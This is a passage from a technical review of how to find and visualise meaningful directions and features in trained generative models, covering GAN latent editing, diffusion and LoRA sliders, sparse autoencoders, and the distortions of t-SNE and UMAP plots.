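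In *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe scores that depend on individual axes as unreliable in high dimensions. Their model uses codes from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to separate an image's content from its artistic style. It represents each with a long vector, and no single number in either vector needs to have a meaning. They evaluate the vectors by checking whether images with the same content or style lie close together and whether a search with one of these images finds the others.

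Carbonneau and colleagues consider modularity more useful than completeness for complex properties. For example, a group of dimensions that contains everything about a speaker's voice and nothing about the words is useful for changing the voice, even if no single dimension in the group has a clear meaning on its own.

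## Finding meaningful directions in trained models

Few developers of large image models train them for disentanglement, so anyone who wants to interpret such a model has to search its latent space afterwards. They usually look for a direction rather than a single coordinate. In a GAN with a standard Gaussian prior, rotating the latent space leaves the prior unchanged, so moving along a coordinate axis is equivalent to moving along a random direction, as Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) note in *GANSpace*. When they tried random directions in StyleGAN2, each one mixed pose with appearance.

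Most methods edit an image by adding a multiple of a direction $n$ to its code:

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative value reverses it. The methods differ in how they find $n$ and in which of the model's internal codes they change.

### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect images that have a property and images that lack it, then subtract the average code of the second group from that of the first:

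$$z_{\text{new}} = z_0 + \alpha\,(\bar z_{\text{pos}} - \bar z_{\text{neg}})$$

*PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to edit StyleGAN2 faces and cats and Stable Diffusion XL chairs, because it is fast enough to respond while the user works. One positive and one negative image are enough to define a direction, but that direction includes every difference between the two images. Averaging over more images cancels the differences unrelated to the property.

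Subtracting the average code of examples without a property from the average code of examples with it gives a direction that also includes differences that tend to accompany the property. Suppose one coordinate of a code controls age (0 for young, 1 for old) and another controls glasses (0 for none, 1 for glasses). An analyst collects 100 old faces, 60 of them with glasses, and 100 young faces, 20 of them with glasses. The average codes are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.2), so the "age" direction is (1, 0.4). Adding it to the code of a young face without glasses, (0, 0), gives (1, 0.4), an old face almost halfway to wearing glasses.

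The analyst can correct the direction to (1, 0) by choosing young faces of which 60 per cent wear glasses, to match the old faces. Collecting more faces in the same way as before would not help, because the old faces would still wear glasses more often. But the analyst can only balance attributes that they have thought of and can label.

### The normal vector of a classifier

Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, use a classifier to find the direction. Their method, InterFaceGAN, works as follows:

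1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes. A separate network, trained on labelled photographs of celebrities, scores each face for age, gender, smile, glasses and pose.
2. For one attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The scores are least reliable for faces in the middle.
3. Train a linear classifier on 70 per cent of these faces to tell the two groups apart from their codes alone. Its boundary is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space of many dimensions.
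4. Use the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, its normal vector, as the direction.

On Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, the classifiers were right about 96 to 100 per cent of the held-out faces with extreme scores and 75 to 90 per cent of all the generated faces, including ambiguous ones. The method also works for properties that no standard dataset labels. After labelling 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, Shen and colleagues found a direction that repaired some of the faults.

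Edits work best near the boundary. Fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from it, so the generator was trained on almost no such codes. When Shen and colleagues moved codes beyond that distance, the faces no longer looked like the same person.

Correlated attributes leak in here too. The table compares the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, with the correlation between the two attributes in the generated faces:

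| Attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and glasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and glasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |

If each attribute's score rises linearly along its direction and the latent codes follow a standard Gaussian, the correlation between two attributes' scores equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. So if a generator reproduces a dataset in which glasses are more common on older men, its directions for glasses, age and gender can't all be perpendicular to one another.

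Shen and colleagues correct a direction $n_1$ by subtracting the part of it that points along another direction $n_2$:

$$n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\,n_2$$

Without the correction, one step along the age direction also moves the code 0.49 of a step along the gender direction. The correction reduces the movement along the gender direction to zero and the movement along the age direction from 1 to $1-0.49^2=0.76$. In the paper's examples, corrected edits made a woman older without making her look male and added glasses without changing age or gender.

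A direction can change other attributes even when its classifier is highly accurate. In a later test on Progressive GAN, *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) moved 2,000 codes along each direction and measured how the attribute scores changed. The smile direction raised the smile score by 0.60 and changed no other score by more than 0.07. The glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.24 but the gender score by 0.37, even though the glasses classifier had been right for 96 per cent of the clear cases.

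### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

StyleGAN, described by Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, has a second latent space that should reduce this problem. An eight-layer mapping network first converts the random code $z$, from the space $\mathcal{Z}$, into an intermediate code $w$, in the space $\mathcal{W}$. Both codes have 512 numbers. The layers that build the image receive only settings calculated from $w$, not $z$ itself.

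Karras and colleagues explain the advantage of $\mathcal{W}$ over $\mathcal{Z}$ with a training set that contains no long-haired men. The Gaussian distribution in $\mathcal{Z}$ has no gap for the missing combination, so the mapping from codes to attributes has to be curved to avoid producing it. Codes in $\mathcal{W}$ need not follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a region empty and let hair length and masculinity each vary along a straight line.

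They introduced two measures to test this. Perceptual path length measures how abruptly the image changes as the code moves from one random point to another:

$$l_{\mathcal{W}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\,d\big(g(w_t),\,g(w_{t+\epsilon})\big)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the code a fraction $t$ of the way along a straight line between two codes, $g$ turns it into an image, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The distance $d$ compares features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two images, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It is divided by $\epsilon^2$ because it behaves like a squared distance. In $\mathcal{Z}$, the path is an arc. A high value can mean that features absent from both end images appear along the path.

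Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary divides the codes by attribute. Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with classifiers for 40 attributes and, for each attribute, discarded the half about which the classifier was less certain. They then fitted a linear boundary to the remaining codes and calculated

$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{40} H(Y_i|X_i)\Big)$$

where $X_i$ is the side of the boundary on which a code lies and $Y_i$ is the label of its image. If every boundary were perfect, the score would be 1.

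Lower is better for both measures. These are the results for generators trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces:

| Generator | Space | Path length | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | $\mathcal{Z}$ | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Traditional, with mapping network | $\mathcal{W}$ | 324.5 | 6.52 |
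| StyleGAN | $\mathcal{W}$ | 234.0 | 3.79 |

Karras and colleagues give figures only for $\mathcal{W}$ in StyleGAN. They compare both spaces within a single network only for a traditional generator with a mapping network added. In that network $\mathcal{W}$ is far better than $\mathcal{Z}$, but partly because adding the mapping network made $\mathcal{Z}$ much worse. Compared with the traditional generator without a mapping network, $\mathcal{W}$ improves path length only from 412.0 to 324.5 and separability only from 10.78 to 6.52.

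StyleGAN's short paths are also due in large part to the random noise given to every layer, which the generator uses to make details such as single hairs. An early version with $\mathcal{W}$ but without this noise had a path length of 446.2, worse than the traditional generator. Adding the noise reduced it to 200.5 but barely changed separability, which went from 3.61 to 3.54. *InterFaceGAN* (2020), the extended version of the work by Shen and colleagues, also reports that linear boundaries separate attributes much better in StyleGAN's $\mathcal{W}$ than in its $\mathcal{Z}$.

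Neither measure would change if someone rotated $\mathcal{W}$ and adjusted the generator to match, because a rotation keeps straight lines straight and flat boundaries flat. The measures can therefore show that good directions exist, but not that any single coordinate is meaningful.

Moving along one attribute's direction in $\mathcal{W}$ can still change a correlated attribute. Shen and colleagues found that StyleGAN's age direction also added glasses, although it was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction. Because the two directions barely overlapped, subtracting the overlap did not remove this effect.

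### Directions without labels

A classifier can only find attributes that somebody has labelled. GANSpace instead ranks directions with PCA, which needs no labels. For StyleGAN, it draws many random codes, converts them to $\mathcal{W}$ and calculates their principal components. PCA would be pointless in $\mathcal{Z}$, where the codes vary equally in every direction. BigGAN, another large image model, has no $\mathcal{W}$, so Härkönen and colleagues apply PCA to the activations of an early layer and use linear regression to find the matching directions in the input space.

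GANSpace tests whether the order of the principal components is meaningful, using a StyleGAN2 model of cats. Fixing the first eight principal coordinates and randomising the other 504 changed the cat and background but kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same. Randomising only the first eight had the opposite effect. Eight random directions did not separate pose and camera angle from the cat and background in this way. In all the models the paper examined, large changes in layout and viewpoint were confined to the first 20 components.

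A component that captures a large variation can change several properties at once. In the face model, the second component mixes head rotation with gender. Härkönen and colleagues reduced the mixing by applying the direction only to the first three layers of the generator, which left a fairly pure rotation. They still had to look through the components and name the useful ones by hand.

Some of the remaining mixing probably comes from the training photographs. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, whereas a family car appeared in woods or city streets. The starting image also matters, since a direction that added wrinkles to adults had no significant effect on a child's face.

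Shen and Zhou's method, SeFa, needs neither labels nor sample images. It uses the weights of the generator's first step, which multiplies the code by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant. Moving the code by $\alpha n$ changes the result of this step by $\alpha A n$, whatever the starting code. SeFa looks for the directions of length 1 that make this change largest:

$$n^{*} = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1}\|An\|^2$$

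The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$ with the largest eigenvalues. Take the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Moving a distance of 1 changes the output of the first step by 3 if both coordinates rise equally, by 1 if one rises and the other falls by the same amount, and by 2.24 if only one coordinate changes. SeFa therefore ranks the first direction highest. The calculation takes less than a second for a full model. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that SeFa is approximately a principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace analyses the codes.

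For StyleGAN models, Shen and Zhou combine the matrices from a chosen group of layers. Ten annotators judged the top 50 directions for each group. In the earliest layers of a model of street scenes, only nine of the 50 directions made an obvious change, and the annotators found nine meaningful. For a model of cars, both numbers were ten.

SeFa can also miss a property that people would consider obvious. On Progressive GAN, the best direction it found for glasses was the same as its direction for gender. Moving along that direction raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by 0.09. Shen and Zhou attribute this to SeFa's objective, under which adding glasses is too small a change to rank highly.

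### Single style channels

StyleGAN2 has a third set of numbers to examine, its style parameters. Each layer computes its own from $w$ and uses them to control the strength of its feature maps, the grids of activations from which it builds the image. A model that makes 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images has 9,088 of these parameters, also called style channels. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) call the space of all of them StyleSpace, or $\mathcal{S}$, in *StyleSpace Analysis*.

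They calculated DCI scores for a face model, using 31 attributes that classifiers had labelled in the generated images:

| Score | $\mathcal{Z}$ | $\mathcal{W}$ | $\mathcal{S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Completeness | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Informativeness | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Unlike path length and separability, DCI scores depend on the axes. The results suggest that single channels in $\mathcal{S}$ are worth examining, which is rarely true of single coordinates in $\mathcal{W}$. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a coordinate of $w$ affects every feature map in a layer, whereas a style channel affects only one.

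Researchers generated 1,000 images to find channels that control one part of the image, and calculated which pixels would change most if each channel changed slightly. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the object or part it belongs to, marked regions such as hair and mouth. A channel counted as local if it affected the same region most in the majority of images and affected any other region at most half as often. Of the 6,048 channels that control feature maps in the face model, 1,871 met both conditions. Over a third of those controlled clothes and about a fifth controlled hair. Separate channels controlled the visibility of an ear, its shape and an earring.

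Their second method starts from 10 to 30 images with a chosen property, such as grey hair. For each channel, it measures how far each example lies from the average of all generated images, in standard deviations, and divides the mean of these differences by their spread. If the examples lie on average 2 standard deviations above the overall average, the channel scores 4 when the spread is 0.5 but only 1 when the spread is 2.

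If everyone with grey hair in the examples is also old, channels for wrinkles will score highly too. But because the method ranks channels separately, the analyst can leave the wrinkle channels unchanged. Subtracting average codes would combine both changes in one direction.

### GAN Dissection

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) looks for objects in the feature maps themselves. It studies Progressive GANs that generate scenes such as churches, kitchens and living rooms, and calls each map a unit because it comes from one channel of a layer.

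The first stage matches units to objects. It enlarges a unit's activation map to the size of the image, keeps the areas where activation exceeds a threshold, and compares them with the pixels that a segmentation network labels as an object, such as "table". The score is intersection over union, the area both regions cover divided by the area at least one of them covers. One unit in a model of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables of many colours and shapes, seen from many viewpoints. Two regions of equal size that overlap by half would score 0.33, so even this striking example is far from an exact match.

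What a unit matches depends on its layer. In a model with 14 layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

A unit may be active where trees appear without helping to produce them. The second stage therefore changes units and observes the result. Setting a group of units to zero switches it off, and setting it to a fixed high value switches it on. The average causal effect on an object $c$ is

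$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

where $s_c$ records whether the segmentation network finds the object at the places where the units were changed. If it finds trees at 60 per cent of these places with the units on and 10 per cent with them off, the effect is 0.5. Bau and colleagues then divide by how common the object normally is, so that rare objects can be compared with common ones.

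An object usually depends on several units, and testing every possible group would take too long. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjust the weights to increase the causal effect on the object, and penalise large weights to keep the group small. As they switched off more of the highest-ranked tree units in a model that generates images of churches, more of the trees disappeared while the buildings remained.

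These edits can be local because a feature map has positions, whereas adding a direction to the input code does not guarantee a local change. The method's painting tool lets a user brush over part of a scene to add or remove an object there. The program switches the object's units on or off at those positions, and the later layers render the result to fit its surroundings. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a summary of the same work by Bau and colleagues, also describes repairing visible faults by finding the units that cause them and switching those units off.

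### Directions in diffusion models

Diffusion models have no obvious equivalent of $\mathcal{W}$, and Preechakul and colleagues found that the starting noise contains little information about what the image shows. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the gradual removal of noise, which leaves the codes without clearly defined axes of meaning.

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues proposed using the activations at the narrowest layer of the denoising network, the bottleneck, as the latent code. They keep the trained network fixed and add an offset, such as one that makes a face smile, to these activations at each denoising step. The same offset has a similar effect on different images, so it works as a direction.

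The edit must enter the denoising step in a particular way. At each step, the model predicts the noise $\hat\varepsilon$ and uses it twice, first to estimate the clean image and then to put some of the noise back:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat\varepsilon$$

If $\alpha_t=0.50$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.51$, raising $\hat\varepsilon$ by 1 lowers the first term by 0.714 and raises the second by 0.700, so the two changes nearly cancel. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the altered prediction only in the first term and the original prediction in the second.

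A direction can also lie in the model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

A rank-4 change to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix needs 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The scale $s$ acts as the step size. At $s = 0$ the model is unchanged, and larger values make the edit stronger.

Concept Sliders (Gandikota et al., 2023) learns one such change for each property. For age, it trains the small matrices to reproduce the difference between the noise the model predicts for "old person" and the noise it predicts for "young person". This applies the subtraction of averages to predictions instead of codes. To limit leakage, the method can compare predictions separately within several groups, such as men and women, which serves the same purpose as balancing glasses across the two age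 groups.

SliderSpace (2025), by an overlapping team, finds properties to control without the user having to name them. It generates many images from one prompt, describes them with an image-recognition network and computes the principal components of the descriptions. It then trains a low-rank change for each component. LatentGandr cautions that the sliders are only as interpretable as this decomposition, and that users may not be able to predict what a slider will do.

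By 2026, these weight changes were a common means of control. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) surveys 51 interactive systems and finds that feature maps and low-rank weight changes are the internal parts they most often let users adjust. It also points out that equal steps in the weights can change the image by visibly different amounts. In PolyGandr, Li and colleagues treat a single direction for the whole space as a fast approximation, because latent spaces can be curved and a direction that works for one image may fail for another.

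### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far produce either a few directions or one for each label. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands at once. It is a small network trained on the activations $h$ of a larger one, which it converts into a much longer list of features $f$ and back:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the features, so most features are zero for any one input. A variant called Top-K enforces this directly by keeping only the $k$ largest features.

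Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the larger network's activations. Raising feature $i$ by 2 adds twice the $i$th column to the reconstruction, so changing a feature is another way of moving along a direction. There are more features than activations because networks may store many rarely used concepts in fewer dimensions, which leaves each dimension with several meanings.

The sparsity penalty also changes when a code is rotated. Suppose each input uses only one of two features, so that typical codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of absolute values is 1 in each case. After a 45-degree rotation, both values have magnitude 0.71 and the sum is 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the original axes, but these match human concepts only if the concepts occur sparsely.

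In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) applied the Top-K variant to a language model that converts each sentence into 1,024 numbers for use in search. Their autoencoder has 12,288 features, of which only 32 are active for each sentence, yet it reproduces 93 per cent of the variance. One feature responds to the number 21 and another to reports of how critics received a film or album. Other features still have several meanings, such as the "Ajax" feature, which responds to the football club, the warship and the Greek hero.

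In one test, researchers searched with a sentence about updated safety guidelines and set the feature for industrial safety to zero. The previous top result dropped to ninth place, and sentences about regulations rose. Such examples show that a feature can affect the search results, but not how many other concepts change with it.

Sparse autoencoders also work on image models. In 2024, Surkov and colleagues trained them on SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image diffusion model, and used the resulting features to compare parts of the network. One part mainly handled composition, another added local detail, and a third controlled colour, lighting and style.

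### Whether features can be changed separately

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders isolate known concepts in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that sets four properties: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and subject area (four values). They also varied how strongly positive sentiment correlated with science as the subject area in the training data.

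For comparison, Mueller and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict each value from the model's activations. The probes had clearly higher MCC than any sparse autoencoder until the correlation between the two values reached about 0.9. The team therefore recommends a method that uses labels when the concepts are known in advance.

The autoencoders had high DCI-ES scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low scores for completeness. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Adding more features to a probe generally brought little improvement beyond about ten.

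These scores suggest that changing one feature should affect one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues took the feature most correlated with each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes at the model's last layer to measure the effect on all the values. They summarise the results with two ratios, both of which can exceed 1. Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own value by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that other concepts' features have on that value.

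These are the averages for training data in which the two values had a correlation of only 0.1. The shift autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of activations:

| Autoencoder | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Top-K | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Shift | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

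A selectivity of 0.29 means the unrelated effects add up to more than three times the intended one. There are seven to nine unrelated values, so on average each moves a little under half as far as the target. For Top-K on Pythia, the figure is roughly 15 per cent. Some features were much more selective than average, so a few concepts can be controlled with fairly little effect on others.

Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 did not consistently reduce selectivity. Top-K's selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma. Leakage therefore doesn't come only from concepts that occur together in the data. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier work by Arad and colleagues, who found that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. But choosing features by their estimated effect on the output made them slightly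 less selective, though their effects were larger.

Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two agreed almost perfectly, with $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00. The features barely interact, so one can predict their joint effect from their separate effects. Yet each feature still changes several concepts. For example, if one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and science by 1, and another raises science by 3, changing both raises science by 4, but the first feature still affects both sentiment and science.

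The selectivity test used short artificial sentences, and setting features to five times their maximum may affect other concepts more than changing them within their usual range. But the concepts should have been easier to isolate than in ordinary text, because they were all known and the autoencoders had learned from sentences that varied in little else.

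## Drawing a learned representation

The methods for finding directions and features mostly return them unnamed, and people usually name them after looking at pictures. A picture can show what one latent dimension does, what activates one unit inside a network, or how a whole latent space is laid out. Drawing any of these involves choices, such as where to start or which distances to preserve, that can change what a viewer concludes.

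### Traversals and exemplars

To make a latent traversal, one picks a starting code, sets one of its coordinates to a series of values, such as the integers from −3 to 3, and decodes each resulting code. The starting code is usually the average code or the code of a real image.

The choice of starting code matters when latent dimensions interact. Ross and colleagues built a dataset called Sinelines in which each example is a curve, the sum of a straight line and a wave:

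$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3\sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

The five numbers are the slope and height of the line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of the wave. If the starting code has an amplitude of 0, the traversals for frequency and phase show identical straight lines, and a viewer would conclude that these dimensions do nothing. With an amplitude of 2, the same traversals change the curve clearly. The code is perfectly disentangled in both cases. An unchanging row from one starting code is therefore weak evidence that a dimension is unused, and it is safer to draw rows from several starting codes.

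The range over which a coordinate is varied also matters, because a narrow range can hide a real effect and a very wide one shows outputs that the decoder never learned to produce. Under a standard Gaussian prior, a coordinate lies between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time and beyond 4 in either direction only about once in 16,000 draws.

Galperin and Köthe illustrate each dimension of their CelebA model with two images, generated by setting that dimension to −4 and 4 and all others to 0. A difference image shows which pixels change between them. Some dimensions, such as the one for head pose, affect the whole image. Others affect a small area, such as the eyes, and the most local one changes only 3 per cent of the pixels. However, the two end images cannot show what happens between them. For example, if a dimension turned an object through a full circle, the difference image would be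 blank.

Their model has 2,352 latent dimensions, too many to look through, so they rank them by a quantity called manifold entropy:

$$H_i = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\tfrac12(1+\log 2\pi)+\log\|J_i(z)\|\big]$$

$J_i$ is the change in the image per unit step in dimension $i$. Doubling the size of this change raises $H_i$ by $\log 2$, or 0.69. The dimensions at the bottom of the ranking contain only noise. But the ranking measures pixel changes, so a shift in gaze can rank below a background change that few viewers would care about.

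Exemplars are examples that score very high or very low on a dimension. The simplest way to find them is to encode a dataset, sort it by one coordinate and display both ends. The images are real, so they don't have the distortions that appear when a traversal goes too far, and the method works even without a decoder. But the images also differ in other ways. If the ten highest-scoring faces are all old and eight wear glasses, the viewer has to guess which property the dimension encodes. A traversal avoids this problem by holding the other coordinates fixed.

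### Pictures of a unit

Feature visualisation makes a picture for a unit inside a network by searching for an input that activates it strongly. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others, who called it activation maximisation:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\; a_i(x)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ for the image $x$. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, then adjusts the pixels to increase it. For a unit that only adds up pixel values with fixed weights, every step adds a multiple of those weights, so the result is a picture of the weights. The activation could then grow without limit, so a practical search also limits the pixel values.

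Olah and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet, an image classifier, in *Feature Visualization* (2017). According to Google Research's summary (2017), the pictures show edges in the early layers, then textures and patterns, and finally parts of objects. The pictures show what a unit responds to but not how the network uses it. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) addresses that gap by combining feature visualisation with other techniques, including attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's classifier (2018) bases its decisions on a few learned concepts. Its display instead represents each concept by prototypes, the training examples that activate it most.

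All of these displays explain classifiers, which take an image and output a label. A generator outputs the image, so changing a latent dimension and decoding the result shows what that dimension does, without any search. Search is still useful for a unit in the middle of a generator. Searching for the code that activates the unit most gives a picture that the generator can produce, which adjusting pixels freely does not guarantee.

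Feature visualisation also works on an encoder, because its input is an image. Prototypes can be used too, in the form of exemplars. Attribution requires a number to explain, such as a class score. A generator doesn't produce one, so someone has to choose it, for instance the smile score a separate classifier gives the generated face.

### Grids and principal components

If a code has only two numbers, a grid of decoded codes can show the whole latent space. Kingma and Welling drew their two-dimensional models this way, spacing the codes so that each cell of the grid covers the same share of the prior. With five columns, the first coordinate takes the values −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28. In a latent space with more dimensions, a grid shows only one flat slice. Any three codes not on a straight line define a slice, and the images on it depend heavily on the choice of codes.

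A projection instead places existing codes on a plot. The simplest method plots the first two principal components (PCA). The axes have a fixed meaning, and one can report how much of the variance they cover. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found that two components covered 49.1 per cent of the variance for mouse brain cells, 6.6 per cent for paragraphs from Wikipedia and 5.8 per cent for human genomes. Some groups that overlapped in the genome plot were clearly separate along the third component.

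If a GAN's input codes have 512 independent coordinates with equal variance, two principal components cover only 2/512 of the variance, or 0.4 per cent. A plot of those two components would be a round cloud whatever images the GAN makes.

Many codes also land on the same point of a plot, so a point does not determine a single code. In *LatentGandr*, Li and colleagues argue that methods for converting points back into codes can work for simple data such as MNIST but lose too much information for large generative models. Their tool uses separate principal components for each neighbourhood of the latent space.

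### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

The two most popular projections, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point's nearest neighbours nearby and give up on preserving larger distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe how t-SNE works. For each point $i$, the algorithm turns the distance $d_{ij}$ to every other point $j$ into a weight, then divides by the sum of the weights to get shares of closeness that add up to 1:

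$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)},\qquad P_{j|i}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq i}w_{ik}}$$

The user sets a number called the perplexity, roughly how many neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ to match it. It then averages $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points to get one value $P_{ij}$ for each pair. On the plot, the corresponding closeness $Q_{ij}$ is proportional to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, where $y_i$ is the position of point $i$. Starting from an initial layout, the algorithm moves the points to reduce

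$$\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

A pair with a large $P_{ij}$ and a small $Q_{ij}$ adds a lot to this sum, so separating true neighbours increases it much more than placing two distant points close together does.

One can picture t-SNE and UMAP as systems of forces in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP differs mainly in its stronger attraction, which produces tighter clusters. On four datasets from biology and text, they measured how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours a plot preserved and how well distances on the plot correlated with the original ones. t-SNE preserved the most neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve distances, had the highest correlations.

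### Why sizes and gaps can mislead

The formula for $P_{j|i}$ shows why the size of a cluster on a t-SNE plot is not meaningful. Suppose a point has neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 3. With $\sigma=1$, their shares are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. Another point, in a group ten times more spread out, has neighbours at distances 10, 10 and 30. To reach the same perplexity, the algorithm sets $\sigma=10$, which gives the same shares. Because the shares are the same, the second group need not appear larger on the plot.

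The distance between two clusters is also unreliable. With $\sigma=1$, the exponential is below 0.00001 for a point 5 units away and practically zero for one 50 units away, so neither counts as a neighbour.

Even the gap between clusters may be misleading. Bergam and colleagues add a constant to every squared distance, which multiplies every exponential for a point by the same number, and that number cancels in the fraction. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 99 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and 10.4. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but the possible t-SNE plots are the same. Bergam and colleagues prove that this method can make the clusters in any dataset as weak as one likes. They tried it on 2,638 blood cells and got a plot nearly indistinguishable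 from the original.

Real high-dimensional datasets can come close to this case because all their distances tend to be similar. Starting from 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues produced very different plots by changing the squared distances by about 1 per cent. They also drew 400 points from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions and added a single point at the overall mean. The two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In 2,000 dimensions, two points from a standard Gaussian are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the mean, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others.

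t-SNE can also hide outliers. However extreme a point is in the data, t-SNE cannot place it further from the other points than about 3.3 times their width, and in practice the distance seldom exceeded 0.2 times their width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, including 50 cases of fraud, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, whereas PCA kept most of them apart. In preliminary tests, UMAP was also unstable on nearly equidistant points, but it was less sensitive than t-SNE to a single added point.

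No method can draw every representation without distortion. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points further away grows at least with the logarithm of the number of points. With enough points, two or three dimensions are therefore too few. But almost all possible patterns are random, and some orderly ones, such as points arranged in a ring, fit easily on a page.

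### How much of a map to believe

Researchers disagree about whether these distortions make the plots useless. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest on the plot. The average Jaccard distance, the share of all these neighbours that appear in only one of the two sets, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 cells. When they ranked cell types by their distance from one another, the ranking on the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original ranking.

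To make their point, they also trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant layout preserved distances about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, on two measures.

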